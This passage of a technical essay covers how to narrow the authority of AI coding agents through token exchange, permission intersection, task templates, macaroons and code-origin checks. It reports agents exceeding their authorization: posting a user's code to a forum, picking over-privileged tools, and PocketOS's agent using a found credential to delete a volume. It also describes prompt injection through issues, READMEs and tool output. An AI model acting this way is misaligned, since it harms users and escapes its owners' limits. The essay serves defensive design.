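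The agent's own identity is better for a job that a whole team relies on, because the job shouldn't depend on Maya staying at the company or run unattended with her wider permissions. Anyone who can edit the schedule or the agent's instructions can use the job's authority, so the company should restrict editing to people who could have approved the job themselves.

A webhook is a message that one service automatically sends to another when something happens, such as a push to a repository. The receiver can usually check a signature to confirm that the message came from the git host, but the signature doesn't establish what the person who pushed is allowed to do.

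Say a contractor is allowed to push to repository 7 but not to deploy, and each push starts an agent that can deploy. If the release team has decided that reviewed changes on the main branch should go live automatically, the run may use the authority the team gave to that process, and the contractor doesn't need permission to deploy. If nobody has made that decision, the run shouldn't be able to deploy. The webhook may contain the contractor's username, which is useful for the log, but the agent can't exchange it for authority to act as the contractor's delegate because a username is not a subject token.

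A company might have an agent reply to new issues in a public repository. A stranger who opens an issue has no authority inside the company, so the run may do only what the maintainers allow for public requests, perhaps reading the public code and posting a reply. In Invariant Labs' test, by contrast, the run that read the hostile issue could also read the user's private repositories.

If the stranger's comment reports a real bug, a maintainer can read it and start a new run to fix the bug. The maintainer is then the initiator, and the run can use the part of their authority that they delegate to it. The agent can read the comment, but the comment adds no permissions.

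**A sub-agent.** Maya's coding agent might give part of its work to a second agent that specializes in running tests. The second agent may use only authority that the first one received from Maya, and preferably less. To arrange this, the authorization server can perform another exchange, with the coding agent's token for Maya as the subject token and the test agent's own token as the actor token. The new token still has Maya in `sub`, but its `act` claim now contains both agents:

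```json
"act": {
  "sub": "test-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The test agent is the current actor, and the coding agent is a prior actor. Jones and colleagues state that a service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Nested prior actors are informational, so the git host can log that the coding agent was involved, but it must not let the test agent write to the branch just because the coding agent could.

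The git host also can't refuse a request because a distrusted agent appears earlier in the chain. A company that wants such a ban has to apply it during the token exchange, when the distrusted agent is still the current actor in the incoming token. The authorization server should also reduce the scope then, since the git host won't compare the new token with the old one.

South argues that a service at the end of a chain must be able to verify the whole path back to the user. This is compatible with RFC 8693 if the service uses the path for its records and not for its access decision. Verification is difficult at present, however. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RFC has no common rules for preserving or validating the path over several exchanges, so the git host has to rely on the authorization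 server that recorded the path.

### The agent's identity or the user's

Designers disagree about how much of an identity an agent should have. Some give each agent a lasting account with its own permissions. Others issue a token with reduced permissions under the identity of the user who triggered the run, so the agent has no access between tasks.

AWS recommends separate identities for agents, with a dedicated role for each type of agent and rules that prevent agents from assuming any role meant for a human. This keeps the logs clear and stops a misconfigured agent from acquiring an employee's permissions. Separate identities also suit long tasks. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks setting up accounts and equipment for a new employee, which it can't do with tokens that expire when one user's session ends.

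A reduced user token has advantages too. The git host already stores Maya's permissions and can apply those limits without a new account for the agent. If the agent has no permissions of its own, there are none for other people to exploit by sending it requests. An AWS Security Blog post describes a similar design in which the agent stores no credentials for the company's data. Each request gets a temporary token bound to the user, and the services that hold the data enforce the limits. South also concedes that a lasting agent identity is a valuable target, because a thief could use it across several systems for a long time.

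Separating identity from permission makes the two approaches easier to reconcile. An agent can have a lasting identity that only lets it request tokens, and receive all its other permissions from Maya for a single task. Her token above works this way. NIST similarly recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them.

If a service accepts only one name, the company must still choose between Maya's and the agent's. Maya's is usually better, because the service will then enforce her limits. The company can send the agent's requests through a gateway that reads the full token, logs both names and passes on a credential that the older service accepts. South recommends such gateways for systems that weren't built for agents. For the nightly job, which has no user, the credential should name the agent.

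### One agent, several people

None of these arrangements works well when an agent serves a group. South describes a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see everyone's salary, but most people in the channel are not. If the agent uses the officer's permissions, it could post those salaries in the channel.

The token in this case could correctly identify the officer and the agent, and the salary database should then accept it. But the token wouldn't identify the other members of the channel, because they made no request. Separate vaults for each user don't help either, because the agent is using the right person's credential and the leak occurs when it posts the answer.

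South generally advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. In a channel, that means using only the permissions that all members share, but he notes that no standard method for this exists. Rules based on the attributes of users and data can approximate it, but they are complicated to set up. Adding one contractor with few permissions could make the agent useless to everyone else, and people who join the channel later may be able to read earlier answers.

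Summaries add another difficulty because an agent might combine several harmless records into something sensitive. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to determine whether users may see such an answer. For now, a company can have the agent use only information suitable for the whole channel and answer more sensitive questions in private, under the permissions of the person asking.

### Where the standards stand

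RFC 8693 and RFC 9449 are published standards-track documents. Work on how to apply them to agents is at a much earlier stage.

NIST's project began with the February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues, which was open for comment until 2 April. The project focuses on agents inside organizations, including agents that develop and deploy software, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The team intends to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. In its later blog post, which draws on the comments, NIST still describes its guidance as planned, with more posts, an online resource hub and formal publications to follow.

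The OpenID Foundation's paper offers advice, not a standard. South concludes that existing methods work when the user is present and the agent uses several tools within one organization, but are inadequate when the agent crosses between organizations or keeps working after the user leaves. Maya's run is therefore a fairly easy case as long as her company controls the git host.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an Internet-Draft from April, addresses the inconsistent ways in which products represent actors. It separates the registered application, the person who authorized the access and the actor using that access, and adds a field for the type of actor, which could identify the actor as an AI agent. A June draft by Prasad and colleagues defines six ways to record a chain of actors, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Both are individual proposals to the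 IETF, where anyone can submit a draft, and they may change considerably or go no further. Drafts expire after six months unless a new version replaces them, which gives McGuinness's draft until 1 November 2026 and the Prasad draft until 17 December.

Another draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, would let an agent use proof of identity from the company's sign-in system to get a token for an outside service. This could help if Maya's team used an external git host, because her company would keep central control over which agents could connect to it. Until the formats settle, a company that combines several identity products should check which name each one puts in `sub` and whether the target service reads `act`.

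## How the agent's authority is made narrower than the initiator's

A token that names both Maya and her agent also has to list what the agent may do. It is safer to list only what Maya, the agent's registration, the task and the company's policy all allow. If the authorization server copied Maya's permissions instead, a run that fixes a test could also read production data and deploy. Copying the agent's permissions would repeat the mistake of Okta's service application, which let an engineer obtain permission to change other people's salaries.

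### The overlap of four lists

For this purpose a permission is a pair of an operation and a resource, such as writing to repository 7. Four sets of these pairs matter:

- *I* contains the initiator's permissions.
- *A* contains the permissions in the agent's registration, which set the maximum for all its runs.
- *G*, the task grant, contains the permissions that the initiator delegates for this task.
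- *P* contains whatever the organization's policy lets agents do.

The run's effective authority should be the intersection of the four sets, meaning the pairs that appear in every one of them:

*E = I ∩ A ∩ G ∩ P*

Suppose Maya has a second failing test in repository 7, and this one queries the staging database. She may read and write repositories 1 to 40, read the staging and production databases, and deploy. The agent may read repositories 1 to 40, write to repositories 1 to 10, and read staging. The task grant covers reading repository 7, writing to one branch of it, and reading staging. The company's policy bars agents from production data and deployments but sets no other limits.

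| Permission | Maya (*I*) | Agent (*A*) | Task grant (*G*) | Policy (*P*) | Run (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read repository 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the chosen branch of repository 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read staging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to other branches of repository 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Write to repository 12 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
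| Read production | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Deploy | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The run gets the first three permissions. It doesn't get Maya's permission to deploy because no other list contains that permission. The agent could write to nine other repositories, but the task grant doesn't include them.

Now Maya asks for a similar fix in repository 12. The new task grant covers reading that repository, writing to one branch of it and reading staging. Maya may write to repository 12 and the policy doesn't forbid it, but the agent's registration allows writing only to repositories up to number 10. The run can therefore only read repository 12 and staging. The agent can still find the fault and suggest a patch for Maya to apply herself. A broader task grant wouldn't help, because a larger *G* never adds anything that *A* lacks. The agent's owner would have to change its registration, and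 the harness should tell Maya this before the run starts, not when the push fails.

Using the intersection of the lists protects against some mistakes. If whoever writes the task grant includes deployment by accident, the agent still can't deploy, because the registration and the policy exclude it. However, omitting a necessary permission from any one list blocks the work.

Software that computes the overlap also has to know which permissions contain others. The agent's registration allows writing to repository 7, while the task grant names one branch. A program that compared only the two labels would find no match and refuse the request. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) cites a Model Context Protocol rule requiring servers to take into account that a broader scope implies narrower ones.

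The formula gives the authority a run should have. PocketOS's agent had more, because it could read a file that contained another token. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme for limiting agents assumes that every route by which an agent can act, including the credentials inside its tools, passes through the component that issues permissions. They call this the scheme's most demanding assumption.

### The same rule on GitHub and AWS

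Some platforms already compute part of the intersection. A company can register its agent with GitHub as a GitHub App, an integration with its own permissions. When the app acts for a user, it can use a user access token, which works only where the app and the user both have access (*I ∩ A*). If Maya loses access to repository 7, the app can't reach it on her behalf either, and if an administrator uses the app, the app doesn't gain the administrator's powers. An app has the same permissions in every repository where an organization installs it, so Maya's company would need two apps to read 40 repositories but write to only 10.

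A GitHub App can also request an installation token, which lets it act as itself. Parkinson and colleagues note that these tokens expire after an hour and that the app can limit them to named repositories and permissions. Those limits are a good way to apply the task grant. But an installation token doesn't depend on Maya's access, so the harness has to check her permissions before requesting one.

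On AWS, a program can get temporary credentials by assuming a role, which is a set of permissions that doesn't belong to any one person. The program can attach a *session policy* when it assumes the role, and the session can do only what both the role and the session policy allow. For example, if the agent's role lets it read staging data and backups, a session policy that allows only reading the staging data removes its access to the backups for that run. A session policy that allows everything gives the agent no permissions beyond the role's.

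The session policy is optional, however, and if the harness omits it, the session gets all of the role's permissions. A resource's own policy can also grant access to a particular session by name, and the session policy doesn't limit that grant. AWS also doesn't automatically check Maya's own permissions, since the role isn't hers.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee an intersection either. Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, an article on Cloudflare's blog, that the authorization server's policy determines what the server issues. A server with a careless policy could return a token as broad as the one it received and still follow the protocol, so a company that wants the intersection has to write it into the policy.

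Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay the same after the server issues it, so even a correct token can become outdated. If Maya's manager removes her write access at 10:10, a token that expires at 10:30 still lists that access. The git host should therefore check her current permissions as well as the token.

### Task templates and the capability ceiling

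Maya won't want to write a list of permissions every time a test fails. Silverlock proposes that someone write a *task template* once for each kind of task. One of his examples is "Reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel."

When a run starts, the system keeps only the permissions in the template that the initiator and the agent service both have. It then applies the policies of the resource owner and the organization. Silverlock calls the result the *capability ceiling*. The agent can ask for less than the ceiling, and it may lose permissions after it reads sensitive data, but it can't gain any. Broader authority requires a newly authorized task.

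A template for Maya's team might allow an agent to read one repository, write to one new branch of it and read staging. The harness would fill in the repository and branch when Maya makes her request, so a single template could serve all forty repositories. If the agent instead chose the repository after reading a README, whoever wrote the README could influence the choice. Silverlock's design sets the scope before the agent starts and gives the agent no part in choosing it.

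Templates need maintenance, and the people who write them may include too many permissions to avoid complaints. Silverlock suggests reviewing templates against records of past runs. The system proposes removing a permission if many successful runs never use it. It proposes adding one if the same refusal keeps coinciding with failed work and both the task's definition and the resource owner support the request. A policy owner decides on each proposal, and any change affects only future runs.

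He is right to leave that decision to a person, because an attacker could make an agent repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and an unused permission might be needed for a rare recovery. Silverlock describes an architecture but reports no tests of it, and Cloudflare sells network services that a company could use to build it. The ceiling is still easy to check, because an administrator can inspect the complete list of permissions before the run begins.

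### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

When Maya's coding agent passes work to a test agent, the test agent's authority should usually be even narrower than the coding agent's. Ibrahim and Li call this progressive narrowing along a chain of delegations *attenuation*.

Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers described in 2014, let an agent narrow its own token without going back to the authorization server. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a short code that protects the list. A function called HMAC produces the code from a key and a piece of text, and nobody can work backward from the code to the key.

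Suppose the git host issues a macaroon for Maya's run, using a secret key *K*:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "run 5512")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = 7")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 10:30")
```

The coding agent receives the three pieces of text and the final code, `s2`. The test agent only needs to read, so the coding agent adds a caveat:

```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "operation = read")
```

It gives the test agent the longer list and `s3`, but keeps `s2`. The test agent can add further caveats in the same way, but it can't remove "operation = read", because the shorter list needs `s2`, which it can't calculate from `s3`. When the test agent makes a request, the git host starts from *K*, recalculates the whole series and compares the last code with the one it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

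A macaroon is still a bearer token, and its caveats only help if the git host can check them.

Attenuation prevents the test agent from getting more authority than its parent has, but it doesn't ensure that the parent delegates the right authority. The parent may hand over everything it has. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents in which a model that delegates work also proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get. The sub-agent's authority derives from a ceiling for the whole task, so a poor proposal can't exceed that ceiling, but it can still include write access that the tests don't need.

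Delegation can branch and merge instead of forming a simple chain, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026). If one test agent served Maya's run and a colleague's at the same time, it would hold both their permissions and could confuse them, as Hardy's compiler confused its customer's authority with its own. The harness can prevent this by starting a separate test agent for each run.

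### Other ways to write the task grant

Templates suit jobs that recur. For unusual requests, researchers have tried to produce the task grant more automatically.

**Rules on tool calls.** *Progent* (2025) presents a system that wraps an agent's tools and checks calls against rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions and can specify a fallback for when Progent blocks a call. A rule for Maya might allow the push tool only on the branch she named. The company can write general rules, and a language model can add others based on the user's request. After a tool returns a result, the model can also check whether the rules need updating.

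The updates create a risk because, according to *Extending the Formalism*, hostile instructions in a tool's result could lead the system to loosen its own restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe Progent as requiring approval before a policy expands, which would help if the person approving reads the request carefully. The written rules also have to be correct and complete.

The MiniScope system starts from the steps the agent proposes. Zhou and Zhang report that it selects permissions that cover those steps and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. It orders OAuth scopes by which ones contain others, then settles the remaining choices with an integer program, a method for finding the combination of yes-or-no choices that minimizes a chosen quantity.

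*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope doesn't address whether the lowest-cost combination of permissions is unique. Suppose an agent needs to know which version introduced a bug, and it could find out from either the repository's issues or its code. Permission to read one doesn't include permission to read the other, so "least privilege" doesn't settle which to grant. The choice depends on the costs that someone assigned to the two permissions.

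The timing of the plan is also a problem. If the agent writes its plan after reading repository 7, a hostile README can influence the plan and therefore the permissions, but if it writes the plan before reading anything, it may not know what the job involves.

Some systems derive permissions directly from the user's request. Zhou and Zhang describe one that issues tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the task, and another, Conseca, that derives rules only from context its operator trusts. CapScope also predicts a set of permissions for the whole task. Its host software checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit before any repository text or tool output is available, so a README can't influence the limit.

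Ambiguity is harder to avoid. "Clean up the old branches" might mean deleting them or only listing the ones to delete, and even an honest system can guess wrong. A wrong guess does less damage if the company treats the inferred permissions as *G* and still intersects them with the other three lists. A model could also choose from approved templates instead of composing a new set of permissions. I would prefer this for a company that wants automatic grants, though a person would have to handle unusual requests.

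### Why telling the agent isn't enough

Telling an agent with broad permissions to use as few as possible takes less work than narrowing those permissions, but the evidence suggests that agents follow such an instruction only some of the time.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the 544-scenario study that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Each scenario gave the agent six simulated tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, any of which could complete the task. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The researchers counted a violation if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

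The rates varied widely among the 11 agents. Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose an over-privileged tool in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Errors had a large effect on the choice of tool. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An explicit instruction to follow least privilege reduced such choices, though less so once errors accumulated. Training aimed at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% of scenarios.

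Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested newer models on a wider range of violations. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorized, and developed them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply. The researchers designed the test environment to allow such actions, but made sure the agent could finish the task without them.

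The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning barely changed the average. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorized action, almost the same as the overall rate.

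In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction. A company that only filters out hostile text would therefore still see many violations.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents decided when to ask.

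Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known violations, and everyday requests may lead to violations less often. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them is therefore too strong. However, they counted only the unauthorized actions they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

Narrow permissions would have prevented many of these violations, whatever the agent decided. If the agent had been allowed to read the forum but not post, it couldn't have put the user's code there.

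### Charging the agent for extra authority

Even a well-chosen grant may leave an agent with several tools that differ in power. Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, in which the agent draws on a limited budget for its authority and can see how much each option would use before it chooses.

The agent begins with a small baseline of free permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, within an envelope that its owner has set in advance. Each borrowed permission has a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing or 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The system multiplies the total weight by

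*s = 1/(1 − φ)*

where *φ* measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. One of these gives *φ* = 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5, and two give *φ* = 2/3 and a multiplier of 3. All three would make the price infinite, and the system simply refuses.

Suppose an agent's baseline lets it read issues in a public repository. Anyone can write an issue, so the session already includes untrusted input, and reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. If the agent also requests write access to the public repository, the session gains a channel to the outside, and the total rises to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. The multiplier of 3 applies to both permissions, so adding write access also doubles the rate for reading the code.

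In the paper's example, an agent repairs a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes, borrows write access for another six, and then returns both permissions. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge for the additional request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

The budget is a weak defense against theft. In a simulated attack, a manipulated agent gained access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out, long enough to copy them. The forbidden combination, not the budget, prevented it from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier adds no guarantee of its own. They chose the numbers for illustration, and the complete system is an untested proposal.

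Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later tested part of the idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeating the 544 scenarios with eight models. In some runs they labeled each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In others they told the model to prefer least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error, with or without the labels. They didn't enforce any restrictions or test budgets or time limits.

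These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the largest gain in tasks completed without a powerful tool:

| Information given to the model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
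| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

The second column counts only runs in which an ordinary tool remained untried. Labels alone halved that figure, but mostly because the model tried the other ordinary tools before choosing a powerful one anyway. It didn't need a powerful tool, because every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The combination did much better, but it lowered the task completion rate by 5.6 percentage points, and the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

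Labels with irrelevant information about response times didn't reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

An agent that uses powerful tools less may also be completing fewer tasks. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's early use of these tools from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%. Without added guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks, usually because it stopped after three errors and reported the problem. Many companies would prefer that an agent changing a production database stop and report a problem rather than work around it.

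Labels and instructions are easy to add, and these results are a good reason to use both. But they affect only which of its available tools the agent uses, so the company still needs to decide which tools to make available.

### When nobody knows what the task needs

Everything so far assumes that someone can write the task grant before the run starts. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete at that point, because the agent may not learn that it needs a resource until it sees intermediate results. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation in advance.

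The proposed solution is to limit the resources an agent can reach and to reuse the organization's existing access rules. It is much easier to say that the work concerns repository 7 than to predict which of several hundred commands will fix Maya's test.

Sometimes Maya's team won't know which repository needs the fix. The cause might be a shared library in repository 12, or something else. The agent may have to search several repositories, but the fix often goes in only one. The team could start with a run that can read several repositories and write to none. Once that run has found the fault, Maya can authorize a second run to write to one branch of the right repository. This also fits Silverlock's rule that an agent can't gain authority during a task.

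Broad read access is itself a risk, as Invariant Labs' test on private repositories showed, so the first run should have no way to publish what it reads. Maya should also check the diagnosis before starting the second run, since a hostile file could have led the agent to the wrong repository.

Elastic least privilege would avoid the interruption by letting the agent borrow access to repository 12 during the original run. But the owner would have to include that repository in the envelope beforehand, so someone would still have to predict what the agent might need, though less precisely.

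Two runs take longer than one, and some tasks will stall because a grant was too narrow. Refusals can also change what the agent does next. Yang and colleagues found that temporary errors push agents toward more powerful tools. They didn't test permission refusals, but PocketOS's agent responded to a credential problem by finding another credential and deleting a volume. A team should remove any spare credentials from the agent's reach before narrowing its grants. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a refusal should state its cause and any less privileged alternative, so that the agent can try that instead of another token it finds.

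## What the origin of the code should change

Before any code executes, a task grant sets what the run may do. The code that uses the grant comes from several places, and often nobody has checked all of it.

### What one run executes

| Code | Who can influence it | Usual check before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main branch of repository 7 | Colleagues with write access | Another developer has reviewed each change |
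| Unreviewed branch | Anyone who can push to repository 7 | None |
| Outside contributor's fork | Anyone with an account on the git host | None |
| Downloaded packages | The maintainers of each package and of the packages it depends on | Perhaps a fixed version |
| Code the model has just written | Whoever wrote the text the model has read | None |

A fork is a separate copy of a repository that lets someone propose changes without write access to the original. Maya's run would include code from a fork only if she asked the agent to test an outsider's contribution, but it can easily include the other four kinds of code. Once the test suite starts, all the code runs under the same user account and can reach the same files and credentials.

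Model-written code is the hardest to classify. Knowing that a model wrote it is little help, since the same model can write a sound fix or a harmful script depending on what it has read. Suppose a package's documentation tells agents to create a "compatibility script" that uploads configuration files. If the model complies, the script looks like the work of Maya's agent, even though the stranger who wrote the documentation decided what it does.

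A company should therefore treat everything the model had read before writing the code as part of the code's origin, record it, and trust the code no more than the least trusted of those sources. Otherwise, text in a README could gain authority it didn't have before because the model turned it into a script. Code that the model wrote after reading only reviewed files still counts as unreviewed, because the model may have made a mistake. Maya's signature on the commit changes this only if she has read the code.

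### How Java checked every caller

Java's designers faced a similar mixture when web browsers began downloading small programs called applets and running them alongside Java's own library. Their solution was *stack inspection*, which Oracle's *Access Control Mechanisms and Algorithms* (2015) describes in detail.

A call stack is the list of functions that have started but not yet finished. If function A calls B and B calls C, all three are on the stack while C runs.

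When Java loads a piece of code, it records the code's source, meaning the address it came from and the certificates of anyone who signed it. A policy gives permissions to each source, and it can also take into account which user the code is running for. Before a sensitive operation such as deleting a file, Java works back through the stack:

1. It looks at the most recent caller. If that caller's source lacks the permission, Java refuses the operation.
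2. If the caller has the permission and has marked this part of its work as privileged, Java allows the operation without checking earlier callers.
3. Otherwise, Java moves to the previous caller and repeats the check.
4. If every caller on the stack passes, Java also checks the callers that were active when the program created the current thread, which is one of several sequences of instructions a program can run at once.

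For example, an applet without file permissions might call a library function to delete the user's password file. The library has permission to delete files, but Java blocks the deletion because the applet is also on the stack. This check keeps the library from becoming a confused deputy.

The privileged mark is for operations that are safe whoever requests them. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486* (2024), a proposal for changing Java, gives the example of a program that isn't allowed to read files but uses Java's time functions. The time library must read its own time-zone data, so it relies on its own permission for that step.

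### Code that has already finished

Stack inspection ignores code that has finished running. Abadi and Fournet (2003) showed in *Access Control based on Execution History* how such code can still do harm. In their example, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file and finishes. The program then deletes that file. Only trusted code is on the stack by then, so stack inspection allows the deletion.

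The program could check the name first, but Abadi and Fournet consider this impractical as a general defense. The program may be an old library whose programmers never thought about hostile plug-ins, and predicting which plug-in it will call may be hard.

Their remedy is to take into account all the code that has run. Each piece of code *c* has a fixed set of static rights, *S(c)*, which depends on its origin and properties. The program also has a set of current rights, *R*, and the system updates this set whenever *c* runs:

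*R ← R ∩ S(c)*

If the plug-in has no right to delete files, *R* loses that right when the plug-in starts and doesn't regain it when the plug-in finishes. The later deletion fails even though a trusted program requests it. Banerjee and Naumann note that this protects callers as well as the code they call.

Trusted code can restore lost rights, but only through an explicit step and never beyond its own static rights. It uses a construct named `Accept` to run the untrusted code, check the result and take responsibility for restoring rights it had before. Auditors can concentrate on these steps.

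Coding agents have the same problem. A package's installation script might edit a test's configuration file and exit. When the test reads that file ten minutes later, a check of the running processes won't find the script.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a history-based rule for agents. A session that has held a permission involving untrusted input stays labeled as having held it, even after it returns the permission. Sub-agents inherit the label, and an agent can't clear it by requesting a new session. The rule relies on the system discarding the session's context, memory and caches when the session ends, since any of these could carry the untrusted input's influence into a later session.

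History-based control may prevent authorized code from running, as Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) point out. A run that used an unfamiliar code formatter could lose its permission to push, even if the formatter only changed the spacing. Abadi and Fournet expected that existing libraries would rarely need `Accept`, but they had not integrated their design into a full platform to find out.

### Why Java and .NET abandoned these checks

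The OpenJDK project deprecated the Security Manager, which enforced Java's permissions, in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in Java 24. Microsoft's .NET platform had a similar system, code access security, which also inspected the stack, but Microsoft doesn't support it in .NET 5 or later.

OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) gives several reasons for Java's decision. A developer who only wanted to limit which files a program could read still had to list permissions for everything else it did. Every caller needed the permission for an operation, so an application also had to hold the permissions of the libraries it used. The easiest solution was to grant everything, which defeated the purpose. The checks were also slow, and they couldn't address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on an industry list from 2020.

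Maintaining the system also took a lot of work, even though very few applications enabled it. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges.

Microsoft's *Code Access Security* warns against using the .NET system to enforce security boundaries based on where code came from, and against running code of unknown origin without other protection. According to Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003*, the system no longer receives security fixes.

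These are good reasons not to check origin separately for every function inside one program, but they don't show that origin is irrelevant. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers and operating-system limits, which confine a whole program and are easier to use. But a container gives all the code inside it the same access. If an agent runs reviewed code and an unknown package in one container, the container should have only the permissions that the company would give the package. The company can avoid restricting the reviewed code by running it in a separate container.

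### What a fork's code may do on GitHub

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, already varies permissions by code origin. A workflow file in the repository describes each job, and GitHub gives the job a temporary token for that repository. When someone proposes a change from a fork, the permissions depend on which of two events the workflow responds to, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains:

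| | `pull_request` from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The proposed change, merged with the original | The original repository's default branch |
| Code the job fetches by default | The same merged version | The default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can write |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

With `pull_request`, an outsider can control both the workflow and the code, so GitHub gives the job very little authority. With `pull_request_target`, only code from the default branch runs unless someone configures it otherwise. This event is useful for jobs such as labeling a contribution, which need write access but don't have to run the contributed code.

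`pull_request_target` becomes dangerous when a developer uses it to test a fork's code with a secret, such as a password for a private package registry, and tells the job to fetch the fork's version. Fetching the code is harmless, but the next step might be `make test`, which runs commands from a file called a Makefile. The outsider can put any commands in that file, and they run with the original repository's token and secrets. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and says it has caused multiple supply-chain compromises.

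An agent that reviews contributions could make the same mistake. If it runs in a `pull_request_target` job and decides to run the tests, the fork's code gets the job's authority, even though the workflow file is trustworthy.

GitHub has tightened the `pull_request_target` event several times. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the workflow file has always come from the default branch since December 2025, so a contributor can't run an outdated workflow by targeting an older branch. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard code-fetching tool that blocks the most common forms of this attack. A job can still fetch the code with an ordinary git command, and a developer can turn off the protection.

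GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) goes further. From 2 December, GitHub plans to block the `pull_request_target` event in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it. GitHub originally scheduled the change for 2 November. Private and internal repositories aren't affected.

Another change limits how code can affect later jobs after it has finished running. Jobs can save downloaded or generated files in a shared cache to speed up later jobs. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes how a job under an outsider's influence could put harmful files in the cache, and a trusted job could later load them. This is the same problem Abadi and Fournet describe, but with whole jobs instead of functions. If people without write access can trigger a job, that job can now only read the default branch's cache, not write to it.

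GitHub's distinction between forks and branches doesn't suit agents well. Maya's agent pushes to a branch in repository 7, so GitHub treats its code as coming from inside the company. The push can start a workflow with access to secrets, and that workflow might run tests that the model wrote after reading a stranger's text. The new protection for fetching code doesn't apply to pull requests within the same repository.

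A company could have its agents work in a fork instead. It could also use a feature in GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* that lets an organization give a contributor write access without letting them run workflows. If the agent has its own account, the company could restrict that account this way and have a person read the change before starting the workflow.

### Claims about the source of a job

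A job may also need access to a cloud service outside GitHub. GitHub can give the job a short-lived, signed identity token, and the cloud provider can exchange it for temporary credentials if its claims meet the conditions of a role. For a release of repository 7, the token might include these claims:

```json
{
  "repository": "example/repo7",
  "repository_id": "700123",
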